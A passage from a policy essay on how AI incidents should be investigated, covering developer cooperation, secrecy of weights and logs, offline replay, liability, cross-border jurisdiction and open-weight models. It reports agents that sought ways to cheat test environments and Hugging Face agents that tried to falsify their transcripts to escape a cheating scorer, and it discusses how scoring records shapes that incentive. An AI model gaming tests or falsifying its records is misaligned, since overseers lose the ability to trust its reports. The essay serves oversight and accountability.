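Developers employ most of the people who understand their systems. The METR and Redwood team relied on conversations with nine OpenAI researchers to understand the incident and how OpenAI had assembled the data. An outside regulator may see only inputs and outputs, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that developers have no standard procedure for disclosing more. A business that rents a model from a developer can face the same limits, because its contract may not mention help with an investigation, according to Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026).

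This justifies involving the developer but not leaving it in charge. The developer's engineers could take part as supervised advisers, as a manufacturer's engineers do in aviation investigations. Three outsiders at OpenAI established a great deal in six days once they had the records.

Some incidents take less specialised knowledge to investigate than others. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) argues that the recent failures came from faulty test environments, and that companies could have prevented them by following security standards that are years old. If that is the main cause, any competent security investigator can find it. But finding out why the agents looked for a way to cheat requires people who understand how the models were trained, and few of them work outside the companies.

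Secrecy is a more practical obstacle. Model weights are valuable, and a stolen copy of a model that can attack other companies would be dangerous. The logs may also describe unrepaired security flaws. But investigators do not have to take the weights or logs off site. At OpenAI they worked on the premises, read unredacted transcripts and published only selected extracts.

The law should let the investigating authority decide what stays secret, with an appeal to a court, because a company's commercial secrets can include the evidence against it. OpenAI limited the report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and removed some context about how the internal model had been trained and used. METR judged that, apart from what the report points out, nothing important to its conclusions was missing.

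Rerunning a dangerous model is itself risky, and OpenAI had good reason to lock the internal model away. Exact replay reduces the risk, because the investigator feeds in the recorded inputs on a computer with no network connection, where the model's commands can't affect anything outside it. Experiments in which the model acts freely need stronger precautions, and for some models they may never be justified.

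Legal Theory Blog's *Celone et al. on Architecting Candor* (2026) presents the argument that product liability law discourages companies from writing down what went wrong, because a thorough analysis of the cause gives plaintiffs evidence of a defect. Companies therefore produce fewer such analyses, and their engineers and boards learn less. Victims may still worry that no-blame investigations will shield negligent companies.

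Annex 13 separates interviews from physical evidence, and the same approach would work for AI. The law could protect what engineers tell investigators while letting prosecutors and plaintiffs obtain the logs and weights through their own proceedings.

American policy is moving towards both leniency and enforcement. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on a software vendor's news page, reports that the Super Intelligence Force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. If that means forgiving the underlying conduct, it goes further than Annex 13, which protects certain records but does not excuse anyone's conduct. In November the Justice Department announced a task force to organise its criminal and civil enforcement on AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence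 Task Force*. An engineer deciding how frankly to describe a failure would want to know whether the report will be read by an agency that limits liability or by the Justice Department.

The argument about candour has a parallel in the Hugging Face agents, which looked for ways to falsify their transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them and fail any agent that had cheated. METR later learned that no such check existed. A developer cannot make a network candid by promising it confidentiality, but can keep the records meant for investigators out of the scoring, so that training never rewards the network for falsifying them. The scorer will then miss some of the cheating.

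The last difficulty is that an investigation may need evidence from several countries. Suppose a Singaporean firm rents an American company's agent and the agent damages a hospital's computers in Australia. Annex 13 would give the investigation to the state where the accident happened, which in aviation normally has the wreckage. Australia would have only the damaged computers. The firm's instructions to the agent would be in Singapore, and the weights and most of the logs would be in the United States. No treaty obliges any of the three countries to investigate or to help the others.

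The developer's country could lead instead, since it can compel the company to hand over the evidence. But that country might want to protect an important industry, so the victim's country would need much stronger rights than Annex 13 gives to a state whose citizens died in a crash. The victim's country should at least be able to examine the records and attend the discussions of causes.

Countries can begin investigating AI incidents at home and share what they learn without waiting for a treaty. The first national air accident investigation agency dates from 1915, according to Winfield and colleagues, 29 years before the Chicago Convention. Arnold and Llerena point out that the EU's AI Act already lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with other countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement.

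Duties on developers have little effect when anyone can download a model and run it privately. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Investigators could get the model's weights within minutes without permission, but its inputs and outputs would exist only on the machines where it had run, some of them belonging to the attacker. Matias and Zhang therefore want incident reporting that is independent of the large developers, so that people who are harmed can report it themselves.
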